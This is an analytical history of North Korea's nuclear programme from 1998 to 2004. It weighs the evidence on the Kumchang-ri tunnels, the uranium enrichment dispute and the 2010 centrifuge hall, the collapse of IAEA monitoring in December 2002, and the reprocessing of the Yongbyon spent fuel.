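On 17 August 1998 the New York Times reported that American agencies had found a huge underground complex, which they believed was the centre of a revived weapons programme. According to the Nautilus Institute's summary in *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998), satellites had photographed thousands of workers digging into a mountainside 25 miles from Yongbyon. Officials had told members of Congress and the South Korean government that North Korea intended to build a reactor and a reprocessing plant inside, and that construction would take two to six years.

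The pictures were good evidence of digging but much weaker evidence of its purpose. In CBS News' *The Last Front Of The Cold War*, the American envoy Charles Kartman spoke of "compelling evidence" of a nuclear purpose. Other officials were doubtful. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that non-proliferation officials in three agencies that tracked secret nuclear programmes had not heard of any such project, and that building a reactor underground would be enormously difficult. Some officials thought the digging was so easy to spot that North Korea must have wanted the Americans to find it, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August 1998* (1998).

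FAS's *Kumchangni* summarises South Korean reports of a high-voltage line, an artificial lake and 400,000 cubic metres of excavation, enough room for a 200-megawatt graphite reactor. An opposition lawmaker in Seoul said the wiring and a dam proved that the site was nuclear, although many other installations need power and water. The volume of the excavation showed only that a reactor might fit. Digging out that much leaves about a million tonnes of rock, which is hard to hide from a satellite but does not reveal what the tunnels are for.

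American officials also disagreed about whether the work broke the Agreed Framework, as the Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* reported. Nobody had seen workers pour concrete for a reactor, and Defence Secretary William Cohen said he had no information that North Korea had violated the agreement.

### Negotiating access

The suspicion nearly ended American funding for the fuel oil. Congress eventually approved $35 million, but the president could spend it only after certifying that North Korea was not conducting nuclear activities outside the agreement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* describes four rounds of talks on access to the suspect site. North Korea said the site had a national security purpose but was not nuclear. It reportedly asked for $300 million to let Americans in, and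 later for a million tons of food.

The two governments reached an agreement on 16 March 1999. North Korea promised "satisfactory access" in May and further visits afterwards, according to the text in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site* (1999). The United States promised a step to improve relations, which later took the form of a project to grow more potatoes. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said her negotiators had refused to pay compensation. Six days after the agreement, however, the State Department announced another 100,000 tonnes of food aid. The department described the aid as humanitarian, and North Korea was suffering a famine, but the timing made it easy for critics to call it a payment.

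### What the American teams found

Fourteen Americans, including technical experts, visited Kumchang-ri from 20 to 22 May 1999. According to the State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), a local official gave them a tour, and they then spent two days underground following their own plan. They measured and videotaped every underground area of the main complex and photographed agreed installations on the surface. Most of the tunnels were still bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

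After reviewing the measurements, the American government concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. According to FAS, the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium-producing reactor, especially a graphite one, and were poorly suited to a reprocessing plant, though North Korea could still have adapted them for one with substantial changes.

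The dimensions of the tunnels at Kumchang-ri were better evidence of whether the site was built for a reactor than the fact that they were empty. North Korea had nine months between the first press reports and the US visit, and the Arms Control Association noted questions about whether it had moved things out beforehand. Removing equipment would have been fairly easy, but disguising a chamber tall enough for a graphite core, its shielding and a refuelling machine would have been much harder.

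A second team visited in May 2000 and found the tunnel complex still unfinished and empty, according to *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). The U.S. government never publicly established what the tunnels were for. North Korea's news agency, quoted by the Acronym Institute, said the visit had put the United States in "an embarrassing position".

The United States negotiated these visits directly with North Korea, and they were not IAEA inspections. North Korea admitted the first team as its guests "on an exceptional basis", so it conceded nothing about the IAEA's right to visit undeclared sites, which it had disputed since 1993. The agreement also covered only Kumchang-ri. If the United States suspected another site, it would have to negotiate again, having already been wrong about this one. May, Braun and colleagues (2001), in *Verifying the Agreed Framework*,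 a study by Stanford University and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, called the supposed reactor a "false positive" and warned that such mistakes damaged both American and IAEA credibility.

### Why centrifuges are hard to find

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Light-water reactors typically need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapon designers usually want about 90 per cent. A centrifuge raises the concentration by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall. Each machine raises the concentration only slightly, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades.

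A reactor is detectable by its heat and its cooling system. A reprocessing plant needs thick shielding, handles intensely radioactive fuel and releases gases such as krypton-85. A centrifuge plant has none of these signs. Its uranium is only weakly radioactive, and the uranium gas is below atmospheric pressure, so a small leak draws air in rather than letting uranium out.

A centrifuge enrichment plant also uses little electricity. A modern one uses roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment work. The plant that North Korea revealed in 2010 had a stated capacity of 8,000 units a year. Even if it used four times as much electricity per unit as a modern plant, it would draw only about 180 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of the small Yongbyon reactor's 20 megawatts of heat.

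A uranium enrichment plant can look like any other workshop. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, noted in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010) that the enrichment plant he saw that year had gone undetected in the middle of a well-known nuclear site. He considered purchases and foreign contacts the best indicators of North Korea's progress, but purchases can't show where the equipment went or whether anyone got it to work.

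### The evidence of enrichment

North Korea's most important foreign contact was Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's centrifuge laboratory and sold the technology abroad. Pakistan's former president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in a memoir that Khan supplied about two dozen centrifuges. *Redefining denuclearization in North Korea* (Hecker, 2010) adds that Khan provided controls and software and trained North Korean specialists. Most of the centrifuges were P1s, an early type with aluminium rotors, and four were P2s, whose stronger steel rotors can spin faster.

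Most of the public evidence comes from Hecker's articles and from Harrison (2005), in *Did North Korea Cheat?*:

| Date | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | North Korea tried to buy two frequency converters, which control centrifuge motors, from a Japanese firm | Enough only for a pilot plant |
| About 2000 | Khan delivered 20 P1 and four P2 centrifuges | Samples to copy, not a working plant |
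| Late 2001 | The CIA reported attempts to buy centrifuge materials in large quantities | Few public details |
| April 2003 | French, German and Egyptian authorities stopped 22 tons of aluminium tubes, part of an order for 200 tons | After the freeze, with no known delivery |
| 2003 | Japan blocked the sale of three more converters | After the freeze, and never delivered |
| 2008 | American analysts found traces of highly enriched uranium on tube samples and documents from North Korea | Possible contamination from imported equipment |

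American intelligence agencies concluded in the summer of 2002 that North Korea had a secret enrichment programme, probably dating from the late 1990s, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. American officials raised the accusation with North Korea in Pyongyang that October. In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea had recently begun building a centrifuge plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

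The purchases were stronger evidence of an enrichment programme than of a plant under construction. A country that buys sample centrifuges and tries to obtain parts in bulk is very probably trying to enrich uranium. The CIA published no evidence that construction had started, and did not name a site.

### Harrison's challenge and the reply

Selig Harrison, a Korea specialist at the Center for International Policy in Washington, argued in Foreign Affairs that the Bush administration had presented a worst case as fact. He wrote that officials in South Korea, Japan, China and Russia had received no evidence that North Korea was building a plant for weapons-grade uranium. A Chinese deputy foreign minister said publicly in 2004 that the United States had not presented convincing evidence of a uranium programme.

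Harrison also thought the known purchases were too small for a production plant. A study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies estimated that such a plant would need hundreds of frequency converters, whereas North Korea had tried to buy two and then three. This was a fair objection to the CIA's confidence about a plant, but weaker evidence that no plant existed, because a country with a large smuggling network may obtain equipment undetected.

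Harrison also argued that North Korea lacked the skill and electricity to enrich uranium. Harrison cited an estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin that 1,300 advanced centrifuges would take three years to make 60 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for a simple bomb. Harrison wrote that such a plant would need an enormous and unbroken supply of power. The supply would have to be steady, but the plant would use less than 200 kilowatts, which North Korea could have produced with its own generators.

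Harrison suggested that North Korea might have wanted only low-enriched fuel for the KEDO reactors, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits under inspection. This is unlikely because of the amount of enrichment work required. One KEDO reactor would need around 20 tonnes of fuel a year. Each kilogram would take about 4.6 units of separative work at the levels North Korea later gave Hecker, 3.5 per cent for the fuel and 0.27 per cent for the waste. The yearly total of 92,000 units is more than 11 times the capacity of the 2010 plant and far more than a small weapons programme would require.

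A plant that makes reactor fuel already does nearly three quarters of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. Making a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 200 separative work units. Producing the necessary 32 kg of 3.5 per cent uranium uses about 147 of them, and raising that to 90 per cent uses only about 54. The plant's operators would, however, have to rearrange the cascades to do this last step.

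Harrison accepted that any enrichment broke North Korea's 1991 declaration with South Korea and so "technically" broke the Agreed Framework. The dispute was mainly about how far the programme had gone and whether it was for weapons.

Mitchell Reiss, who had directed policy planning at the State Department under Bush, and Gallucci, the American negotiator of the Agreed Framework, published a reply in Foreign Affairs. In a passage quoted by the blog post *Yes, Selig Harrison, North Korea Cheated*, they wrote that American suspicions were well founded and several years old. The Clinton administration had been unable to certify to Congress in 1999 and 2000 that North Korea was not pursuing enrichment. This was a good answer to the charge that Bush officials had invented the issue to escape the agreement, but it did not show that a large plant was under construction in 2002.

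American officials later became more cautious too. In February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, who coordinated intelligence on North Korea, told a Senate committee that analysts had high confidence in 2002 that North Korea was trying to acquire an enrichment capability. They had only medium confidence that the effort was continuing. Newspapers presented this as a retreat, but Arms Control Wonk (2007) noted that reporters had published doubts about the CIA's estimate as early as 2003. DeTrani's statement weakened the prediction that a plant would be working by the middle of the decade, but not the evidence of North Korea's earlier purchases.

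### The centrifuge hall of November 2010

On 12 November 2010 North Korea took Hecker and two Stanford colleagues to a renovated building at Yongbyon's fuel fabrication site. From an observation deck they saw centrifuges in two halls, each about 50 metres long. The chief process engineer said 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades were enriching uranium to 3.5 per cent for a small light-water reactor under construction nearby. Hecker had expected a few dozen older machines at most.

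The visitors hurried through and could not confirm that the plant was running, but they could compare the engineer's figures with what they saw. A capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year from 2,000 centrifuges is four units per centrifuge, which fits the P2 design better than the weaker P1. At that capacity, the plant could make up to 2 tonnes of reactor fuel a year, or up to 40 kg of weapons-grade uranium if North Korea reconfigured it. In *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, Albright and Brannan (2011) judged that North Korea had apparently copied the P2 and, if its statements were accurate, had done better than Iran in less time.

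North Korean officials said they had begun construction only in April 2009. Hecker (2010), in *What I Found in North Korea*, did not believe them, because buying the materials, making the parts and getting cascades to run smoothly takes much longer than 19 months. He thought North Korea had most likely built and tested the equipment elsewhere over many years and then moved it in. The move must have come after February 2008, when Hecker visited the building and it still housed equipment for making reactor fuel.

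The hall therefore disproved North Korea's denials and made Harrison's suggestion that there might be "no coherent program at all" very hard to defend. It also made the reported purchases before 2002 look like early steps in a serious effort. Hecker concluded that the intelligence behind the 2002 accusation had not been faulty and blamed the Bush administration for ending the agreement without preparing for the consequences.

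That conclusion is fair for the purchases but gives too much credit to the CIA's estimate of a plant. Starting with Khan's two dozen centrifuges when the freeze ended in late 2002, North Korea could have reached 2,000 by 2010 by adding about 250 a year. It could equally have had hundreds already in 2002. The hall is consistent with both histories, and with a programme that aimed at weapons, reactor fuel or both.

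Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges need, might provide better evidence about the freeze years. Officials at Yongbyon told Hecker that the equipment for making uranium tetrafluoride, which is converted into hexafluoride, corroded beyond use while the plants were frozen. Yet the nuclear material that Libya gave up in 2003 reportedly included hexafluoride from North Korea. If that report is correct, North Korea either had an older stock or made the gas somewhere inspectors were not watching.

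An undeclared plant may also have existed elsewhere. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) identified a building near Pyongyang where it said North Korea had enriched uranium for more than a decade, possibly as long as 15 years. If it was 15 years, enrichment began in about 2003, which would make the CIA's claim of construction in 2002 much more plausible. But a start in 2007 or 2008 would also fit the account.

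### Weapon design work

North Korea could also work on a bomb without using any nuclear material. In an implosion weapon, explosives around a plutonium core have to detonate almost simultaneously to squeeze it evenly. Engineers can test the explosives with another metal in place of the plutonium, so the tests don't change the plutonium accounts or require breaking a seal.

South Korea's intelligence service told legislators in July 2003 that North Korea had conducted about 70 high-explosive tests linked to nuclear weapons at Yongdok-dong, near Kusong, including some during the freeze. The CIA told Congress the following month that North Korea had validated the designs of simple fission weapons without a nuclear test. Neither agency published its evidence. Satellites can photograph a test site and its craters, but the images may not show whether the tests were for nuclear weapons, because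 armies also test shaped explosives for conventional weapons.

American estimates of what North Korea had produced were inconsistent. In late 2001 and late 2002, the intelligence agencies stated that North Korea already had one or two weapons. In January 2003, according to the Nautilus Institute, the CIA returned to its earlier, more cautious wording that North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two. Inspectors at Yongbyon could not have settled whether North Korea had weapons, because the Agreed Framework gave them no role in looking for weapons or explosive tests.

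### What the Additional Protocol would have added

The IAEA had already begun to address undeclared sites. After the failures in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s, its board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, a voluntary supplement to a country's safeguards agreement. According to May and colleagues, the protocol requires a government to report nuclear research and enrichment work even when no nuclear material is involved yet, describe the buildings on its nuclear sites, and declare certain equipment. It also lets inspectors take environmental samples at places other than declared plants.

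The protocol also makes visits easier to justify. For a special inspection under an ordinary safeguards agreement, the IAEA has to argue that it cannot do its job without access. Under the protocol, inspectors need only show a question or inconsistency to resolve. They can also ask to enter other buildings on a declared nuclear site at short notice, often within 24 hours. That right would have dealt directly with the dispute over support buildings at Yongbyon and helped inspectors look for a centrifuge hall on the same site.

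It would have been less useful against a plant elsewhere. A government hiding centrifuges would leave them out of its declaration, and inspectors would still need a location before asking to visit. But they could have compared the declaration with information from foreign suppliers, and an undeclared order for centrifuge parts would have given them reason to ask questions. At Kumchang-ri, the IAEA could have asked to check the tunnels without the confrontation of a special inspection.

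North Korea never accepted the protocol, so none of this applied there. The Agreed Framework predated the model protocol by three years and did not require North Korea to adopt later safeguards. Even with the protocol in force, officials could have turned inspectors away. May and colleagues found that specialists disagreed about whether to press for the protocol. James Larrimore, a former IAEA safeguards expert, thought more inspections under the existing agreement would be more useful. Richard Hooper, who had led the IAEA's work on the new rules, wanted to use them if North Korea would consent.

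## October 2002 to January 2004: the end of monitoring and the reprocessing of the fuel

The American accusation about enrichment led to the end of the freeze within three months. KEDO stopped fuel oil deliveries in November 2002, and on 21 December North Korea began cutting the IAEA's seals at Yongbyon. Inspectors reported this the same day. Governments then argued for months about how to respond, while North Korea restarted the reactor and, by its own account, extracted the plutonium from all 8,000 spent rods by the end of June 2003.

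### Kelly's visit to Pyongyang

James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, led a delegation to Pyongyang from 3 to 5 October 2002. Kelly told PBS a month later that he had gone to tell North Korea quietly that it had to stop enriching uranium, or it would be very difficult to do business with the United States. The officials he met included Kang Sok Ju, who had signed the Agreed Framework. On 16 October the United States announced that Kang had admitted to the enrichment programme.

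Accounts of the meeting differ. Kerr (2002), in *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, reported that Kelly had confronted Kang with intelligence data. According to The Korea Times (2007), the Americans said they had compelling information but did not present it, and nobody discussed how far the programme had got. In a 2010 letter to the editor of The Korea Times, *North Korea Has Uranium Enrichment Program*, an American official conceded that Kang had never specifically said "yes, we have" such a programme, and relied instead on Kang's other statements.

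North Korea published its own version of Kang's reply on 25 October. Its news agency wrote in English that Kang had claimed the right to possess nuclear weapons and anything more powerful. It wrote in Korean that North Korea "was bound to have something more powerful than that", which could be a threat, a claim to a right or a hint that it already had something. Neither version mentions uranium.

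Kang probably said something defiant that the Americans took as an admission. Intelligence agencies had reached their conclusion before Kelly left, so the American case did not depend on what Kang said. But KEDO's members cited the reported admission when they stopped the oil shipments.

### The oil suspension

Secretary of State Colin Powell said on 20 October that North Korea's admission had nullified the Agreed Framework. According to a chronology by the Congressional Research Service, South Korea's president, Kim Dae Jung, told President Bush on 26 October that the agreement had kept North Korea from developing plutonium weapons, and urged him not to create a new crisis by scrapping it. In early November South Korea and Japan objected to the American plan to suspend the oil shipments.

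Bush decided on 13 November to stop heavy fuel oil deliveries after that month's shipment of 42,500 tonnes, which had already left Singapore. KEDO's board, which included South Korea, Japan and the European Union, announced the suspension the next day. It made further shipments conditional on "concrete and credible actions" to dismantle the enrichment programme (KEDO 2002).

There was a case for stopping the oil, since North Korea appeared to be accepting it in return for giving up one route to a bomb while working on another. But the plutonium was the more immediate danger. The spent rods contained enough for several weapons, whereas the CIA did not expect a working centrifuge plant until about the middle of the decade. Stopping the oil was also the most obvious response if North Korea broke the freeze, and KEDO had already done so five weeks before the first seal was cut. KEDO could still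 offer to resume deliveries, and its builders were still working on the new reactors.

### The letter of 12 December

The IAEA had written to North Korea on 17 and 18 October to ask whether the American report was accurate, but got no answer. On 29 November its board passed a resolution demanding one, and North Korea's foreign minister replied that his government could not accept the resolution.

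Ri Je Son, the head of North Korea's atomic energy department, wrote to the IAEA on 12 December that North Korea was lifting the freeze to generate electricity. He asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras from all the plants. Ri called this a "just counter measure" to the collapse of the Agreed Framework and warned that North Korea would act alone if the agency was slow.

ElBaradei proposed an urgent meeting of technical experts to plan a change from monitoring idle plants to inspecting working ones, with the existing equipment left in place until then. He did not insist that the plants stay shut. North Korea refused on 14 December, arguing that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States. According to the IAEA, North Korea asked only that the inspectors be present to remove and collect the equipment. ElBaradei replied that his staff needed time to decide which seals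 and cameras could be removed.

### 21 to 31 December: seals, cameras and inspectors

North Korea started a week later. The IAEA's report to its board gives the sequence.

| Date | Place | What North Korea did | What the IAEA could no longer confirm with its equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December | 5 MWe reactor | Cut most seals, disabled cameras, removed the devices guarding 20 damaged spent rods in dry storage | That nobody was loading or starting the reactor |
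| 22 December | Spent fuel pond | Cut all seals, disabled all cameras | That the 8,000 rods were still in place |
| 23 December | Fuel rod fabrication plant | Cut seals on equipment and nuclear scrap | That nobody was making fuel |
| 23–24 December | Radiochemical Laboratory | Detached seals, disabled cameras | That the plant was idle and its plutonium untouched |

On the first day, the agency sent North Korea a list of the equipment that inspectors would need once the plants were running. North Korea could have removed only the equipment not on the list and left the pond sealed. Instead, it ignored the list and cut the pond seals the next day, although it did not need the spent fuel to restart the reactor.

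Inspectors watched all this but could not stop it. Yousry Abushady, an IAEA official in Vienna, recalled that the North Koreans covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. About a hundred North Korean officials and staff looked on as the monitoring equipment came down. The inspectors kept the cut seals and the video cards and tapes from all 15 cameras. These could still provide evidence of any tampering in the preceding weeks.

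The agency had two people on site for a few more days. They saw technicians preparing the reactor for a restart, and by 26 December they had counted about 1,000 fresh fuel rods moved there. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Orders U.N. Nuclear Inspectors to Leave* (2002) put the number at 2,000 a day later, in a store near the reactor. The Congressional Research Service's chronology describes the rods moved on 26 December as spent fuel from the pond, but the agency had reported fresh fuel. The difference is important because moving spent fuel would have been a sign of reprocessing rather than a restart.

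North Korea still said that it only wanted electricity. ElBaradei answered, in a statement by the IAEA (2002), that the reprocessing plant was "irrelevant" to producing electricity. The reactor's 5 megawatts of electricity would also replace very little of the roughly 220 megawatts that a full year's oil could generate. North Korean officials later said that the reactor also heated the nearby town, in place of 10,000 tonnes of oil a year. That much oil provides about 13 megawatts of heat on average, which a reactor producing 20 megawatts of heat could cover. North Korea's energy argument was therefore partly true of the reactor. It justified the Radiochemical Laboratory by saying that it had to prepare for spent fuel from its future power plants, which were years from completion.

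On 27 December North Korea told the IAEA that the inspectors' job had ended with the freeze and that they should leave. ElBaradei asked North Korea to let them stay while operators loaded the reactor. The next day, North Korean officials told the inspectors that there would be no reply, and the last two left on 31 December. The IAEA's *News Update on North Korea, 30 December 2002* (2002) reprints ElBaradei's comments to CNN that "we are completely out" and that the agency had no idea what would happen in the coming weeks.

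### From Vienna to the Security Council

On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's board deplored North Korea's actions and asked for a meeting with IAEA officials as a first step towards restoring the seals and cameras. Four days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

North Korea claimed that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the day after the announcement, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993, before suspending its first withdrawal. Du Preez and Potter (2003) reported in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* that most governments expected the withdrawal to take effect on 10 April instead. The dispute does not affect the legality of North Korea's actions in December, because on either date it was still in the treaty when it cut the seals and expelled the inspectors.

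In the same notice, North Korea said it had "no intention of making nuclear weapons". A year later, its deputy foreign minister said that the plutonium was originally for peaceful use but that American hostility had changed its purpose, according to *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (Hecker, 2004).

On 20 January, Powell called for the board to refer the case to the Security Council. The IAEA postponed an emergency meeting at South Korea's request, so the board did not vote until 12 February. According to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003), the board found North Korea in further non-compliance and referred it to the Council by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining.

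The Council passed the case to its members' experts on 19 February. Five days later China and Russia blocked an informal discussion among the five permanent members. The full Council discussed North Korea in closed session on 9 April, the day before most governments expected the withdrawal to take effect. Its president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern", but the Council did not issue a statement or impose sanctions.

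China and Russia could veto any resolution, and both thought Security Council action would make a settlement harder. Russia would have backed the board's referral if the United States and North Korea had been talking directly. Its deputy foreign minister, Alexander Losyukov, told a newspaper in February that North Korea had no nuclear weapons programme. North Korea later said it had by then been reprocessing fuel for about a month.

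Du Preez and Potter give several more reasons. North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war, and the Council was bitterly divided over the invasion of Iraq, which had begun on 19 March. Pakistan, then a Council member, was outside the treaty and suspected of helping North Korea with enrichment. The United States had helped put the case on the agenda but, in their account, did not press for action. RFE/RL (2003) reported that American officials had wanted a statement condemning North Korea. Both accounts can be true if Washington sought a rebuke but made little effort to get one. In June it circulated another draft statement, which China and Russia reportedly opposed as well.

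### The other options

The American government had nearly four weeks between the first cut seal and the reported start of reprocessing. It discussed force, economic pressure and a new agreement, but it did not settle on a response that might have kept the rods in the pond.

Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said on 23 December that the United States could fight North Korea and Iraq at the same time. In March the Pentagon ordered 24 long-range bombers to Guam, and Bush described military action as a "last choice". The main objection to an attack was the likely retaliation. Much of North Korea's artillery was aimed at Seoul, and the United States had about 37,000 troops in South Korea. Roh Moo-hyun, South Korea's president-elect, said in February that an attack could set off a war across the peninsula and that he opposed even considering one.

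With oil shipments already suspended, the United States had little trade or aid left to cut. China, North Korea's main supplier, had much more influence. It reportedly shut an oil pipeline for three days in March and helped bring North Korea to talks in Beijing the following month. As far as the public record shows, it did not make supplies conditional on the inspectors' return.

In October 2002, North Korea asked for a non-aggression treaty. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage said in January 2003 that Congress would never approve one, but that the United States could give a written assurance. Bush offered to consider food and energy aid if North Korea dismantled its weapons programmes. The two governments disagreed about the order of these steps. North Korea also wanted to meet the Americans alone, while the Bush administration insisted on including other countries in the region.

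Powell warned in late February that reprocessing would change "the entire political landscape". Yet when North Korea announced in July that it had finished reprocessing, no military action or UN sanctions followed. The North Koreans seem to have been unsure what the United States would tolerate. In January 2004 their deputy foreign minister asked American visitors whether the United States might attack if it decided that reprocessing had crossed a "red line".

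### The reactor restarts

North Korea announced on 5 February 2003 that the 5 MWe reactor was running again, 46 days after it cut the first seal. American officials said on 26 February that satellite evidence confirmed the restart. In December, North Korea had told inspectors that the restart would take one to two months. Squassoni (2003) reports in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, a briefing for Congress, that American officials had expected it to take 12 to 18 months. They apparently overestimated how much repair work the reactor would need after its long shutdown.

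The new fuel was a less immediate problem than the old, because the reactor would produce about 6 kg of plutonium a year and take at least four years to match the amount already in the pond.

### Conflicting claims about reprocessing

American satellites detected trucks near the pond in late January. The trucks could have been carrying spent rods to the Radiochemical Laboratory, but Wolfsthal noted at the time that the cargo might also have been fresh fuel for the reactor.

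On 18 April North Korea's news agency announced in English that the country was successfully reprocessing the 8,000 rods. In the Korean text, it was only on the verge of doing so, and the agency withdrew the English version. A week later, at the talks in Beijing, the North Korean envoy Ri Gun said that his country had already reprocessed all of them. American and South Korean intelligence agencies disputed this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *First U.S., N. Korea Talks End in Confusion*. On 8 July North Korean diplomats in New York reportedly told American officials that the reprocessing had ended on 30 June.

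Engineers at Yongbyon later gave Hecker a more detailed account. They said they had reprocessed the rods in one continuous campaign from mid-January to the end of June, working around the clock at up to 375 kg of uranium a day. At that rate, 50 tonnes of fuel would take 133 days, and the campaign they described lasted about 166. The plant would have needed about 60 rods a day, or three cans' worth, well below the eight to ten cans a day that Wolfsthal thought technicians could open. The account is physically plausible, but its figures could have been invented to fit.

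The engineers' account contradicts Ri Gun's, because it implies that the plant was only about 60 per cent of the way through the fuel when he spoke. It also implies that the American agencies missed the start of reprocessing, which officials had been confident in January that they could detect. At the end of February, six weeks into the campaign the engineers described, American sources told the Los Angeles Times that they had seen activity at the plant but no increase, and could not tell whether reprocessing had begun. In May officials still could not confirm that it was happening on a large scale.

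### The krypton-85 readings

The best remote evidence of reprocessing is krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms in reactor fuel and escapes when operators cut up and dissolve the rods. It does not react with other substances, so a plant cannot easily trap it. Its half-life is nearly 11 years, so rods discharged in 1994 still contained more than half of their krypton-85 in 2003. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) reported that the United States was thought to have detectors in South Korea, at sea and on aircraft.

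According to Squassoni, early tests were inconclusive, but later ones suggested some reprocessing had taken place. In mid-July, Japanese media quoted American sources as saying the gas had been detected near Yongbyon. About a week later, PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Reportedly Operating Secret Nuclear Facility* (2003) reported that American defence officials suspected the emissions came from a second, secret plant. The American officials admitted that the evidence was not conclusive, and South Korean officials played it down.

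Krypton readings are a much better guide to whether a plant is working than to how much fuel it has processed. A detector measures the concentration of the gas in the air that reaches it, which depends on wind and distance as well as the amount released. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that a reading would therefore not show how many of the 8,000 rods North Korea had reprocessed.

It is easier to trace krypton to its source when the plant is known and the detectors are close. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, a study by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, found that two or three monitoring stations downwind of Yongbyon would be enough to verify that its plant was shut. A small hidden plant is much harder to find, because the krypton it releases soon becomes indistinguishable from the krypton already in the atmosphere. The 2003 readings are good evidence that North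 Korea reprocessed some fuel, but they do little to show that it had a second site.

### Hecker's visit in January 2004

On 8 January 2004 North Korea took five Americans, including Hecker, to Yongbyon. They were the first foreigners known to have seen its main nuclear plants since the inspectors left. Hecker thought North Korea had invited them because it feared the United States did not believe its claims.

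The control room displays and a plume of steam from the cooling tower showed that the reactor was running. The 50 MWe reactor had badly deteriorated. Its concrete had cracked, its steel had rusted, and there were no cranes on the site. North Korea said this reactor had been within a year of completion in 1994. It was now much further from completion, so the freeze had done lasting damage to the larger part of the plutonium programme.

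In the spent fuel building, a thin sheet of ice covered the pond. The plates that had locked the cans in place were missing, as were many of the cans, and others stood open. Hecker was worried that the closed cans might still hold fuel, so his hosts let him choose one at random and open it under water, and it was empty. One empty can was weak evidence, because he would have had a 50% chance of picking one even if half the closed cans still held fuel. But together with the rest of what he saw, it convinced him that the rods were gone.

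The fuel rods could have been moved to another store instead of the reprocessing plant. Hecker considered this possible but said it would be a serious safety hazard. He asked to see the building where fuel enters the Radiochemical Laboratory, but his hosts refused, saying nobody was working there. In the laboratory, he saw well-kept equipment and met engineers who answered his questions about the chemistry competently. He could not tell whether the plant had run in the first half of 2003.

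The North Koreans then brought out two glass jars. They said one held 150 grams of plutonium oxalate, a green powder, and the other 200 grams of plutonium metal in the shape of a small funnel, left over from a casting. Hecker held the second jar in a gloved hand. It was heavy and, although the building was unheated, slightly warm. Both are consistent with plutonium, and 200 grams of it gives off a little under half a watt of heat. A radiation detector also responded near the box. The dimensions Hecker estimated imply that the funnel had a volume of about 14 cubic centimetres and, at the density his hosts gave, a weight of 210 to 225 grams.

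All this was consistent with plutonium metal, but Hecker could not identify it for certain or tell when North Korea had separated it. The centre's director remarked that Hecker would need to measure the americium, the same test that had exposed the discrepancies in 1992. It would have given a clear answer, because the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 would by then have been about 0.95 in plutonium purified in the spring of 1990, but only about 0.03 in plutonium purified in mid-2003.

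Hecker concluded that North Korea could probably make plutonium metal. He saw no evidence that it could build a bomb, and told his hosts so when they asked whether he was now convinced of their "deterrent". The deputy foreign minister denied that North Korea had any equipment or scientists for enriching uranium, a claim that its centrifuge hall disproved in 2010.

### How much plutonium North Korea recovered

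Squassoni and Hecker both estimate that the rods contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, enough for five or six weapons. North Korea would have recovered somewhat less: 22 to 27 kg if it lost a tenth in reprocessing, or 17 to 21 kg if it lost 30 per cent, as it reported doing in its 1990 test. The lower range is enough for about four weapons at 5 kg each.

Nobody outside North Korea could check these figures, because it had never let inspectors measure the plutonium in the canned fuel. Dissolving the rods also destroyed the evidence that the IAEA had spent seven years trying to measure. Hecker could not see the waste tanks, but the engineers told him that they had mixed the new waste with the waste from 1990. If so, they had contaminated the other main record of how much plutonium North Korea separated before the first inspections.

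### The timetable

Forecasts of how quickly North Korea could extract the plutonium had varied enormously.

| Source of forecast | Time needed | Work included |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA officials, December 2002 | 1 month | Separating enough plutonium for five bombs |
| Squassoni, shortest estimate | 5–6 months | Preparing the plant, reprocessing, making bomb parts |
| Squassoni, longer estimate | 10 months | The same |
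| IAEA officials cited by Squassoni | 2 years | Separating 25 kg |

The one-month forecast reported by Inter Press Service (2002) would have required the plant to work more than four times as fast as its engineers later said it could. Squassoni's shortest estimate was close to North Korea's own account, in which reprocessing ended just over six months after the country cut the first seal.

| Date | Days since first cut seal | Event |
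|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2002 | 0 | Seals cut at the reactor; inspectors inform Vienna |
| 22 December | 1 | Seals cut at the spent fuel pond |
| 31 December | 10 | Last inspectors leave |
| 6 January 2003 | 16 | IAEA board's first resolution after the breach |
| 10 January | 20 | North Korea announces treaty withdrawal |
| Mid-January | About 25 | Reprocessing starts, by North Korea's account |
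| 5 February | 46 | North Korea announces reactor restart |
| 12 February | 53 | IAEA board refers the case to the Security Council |
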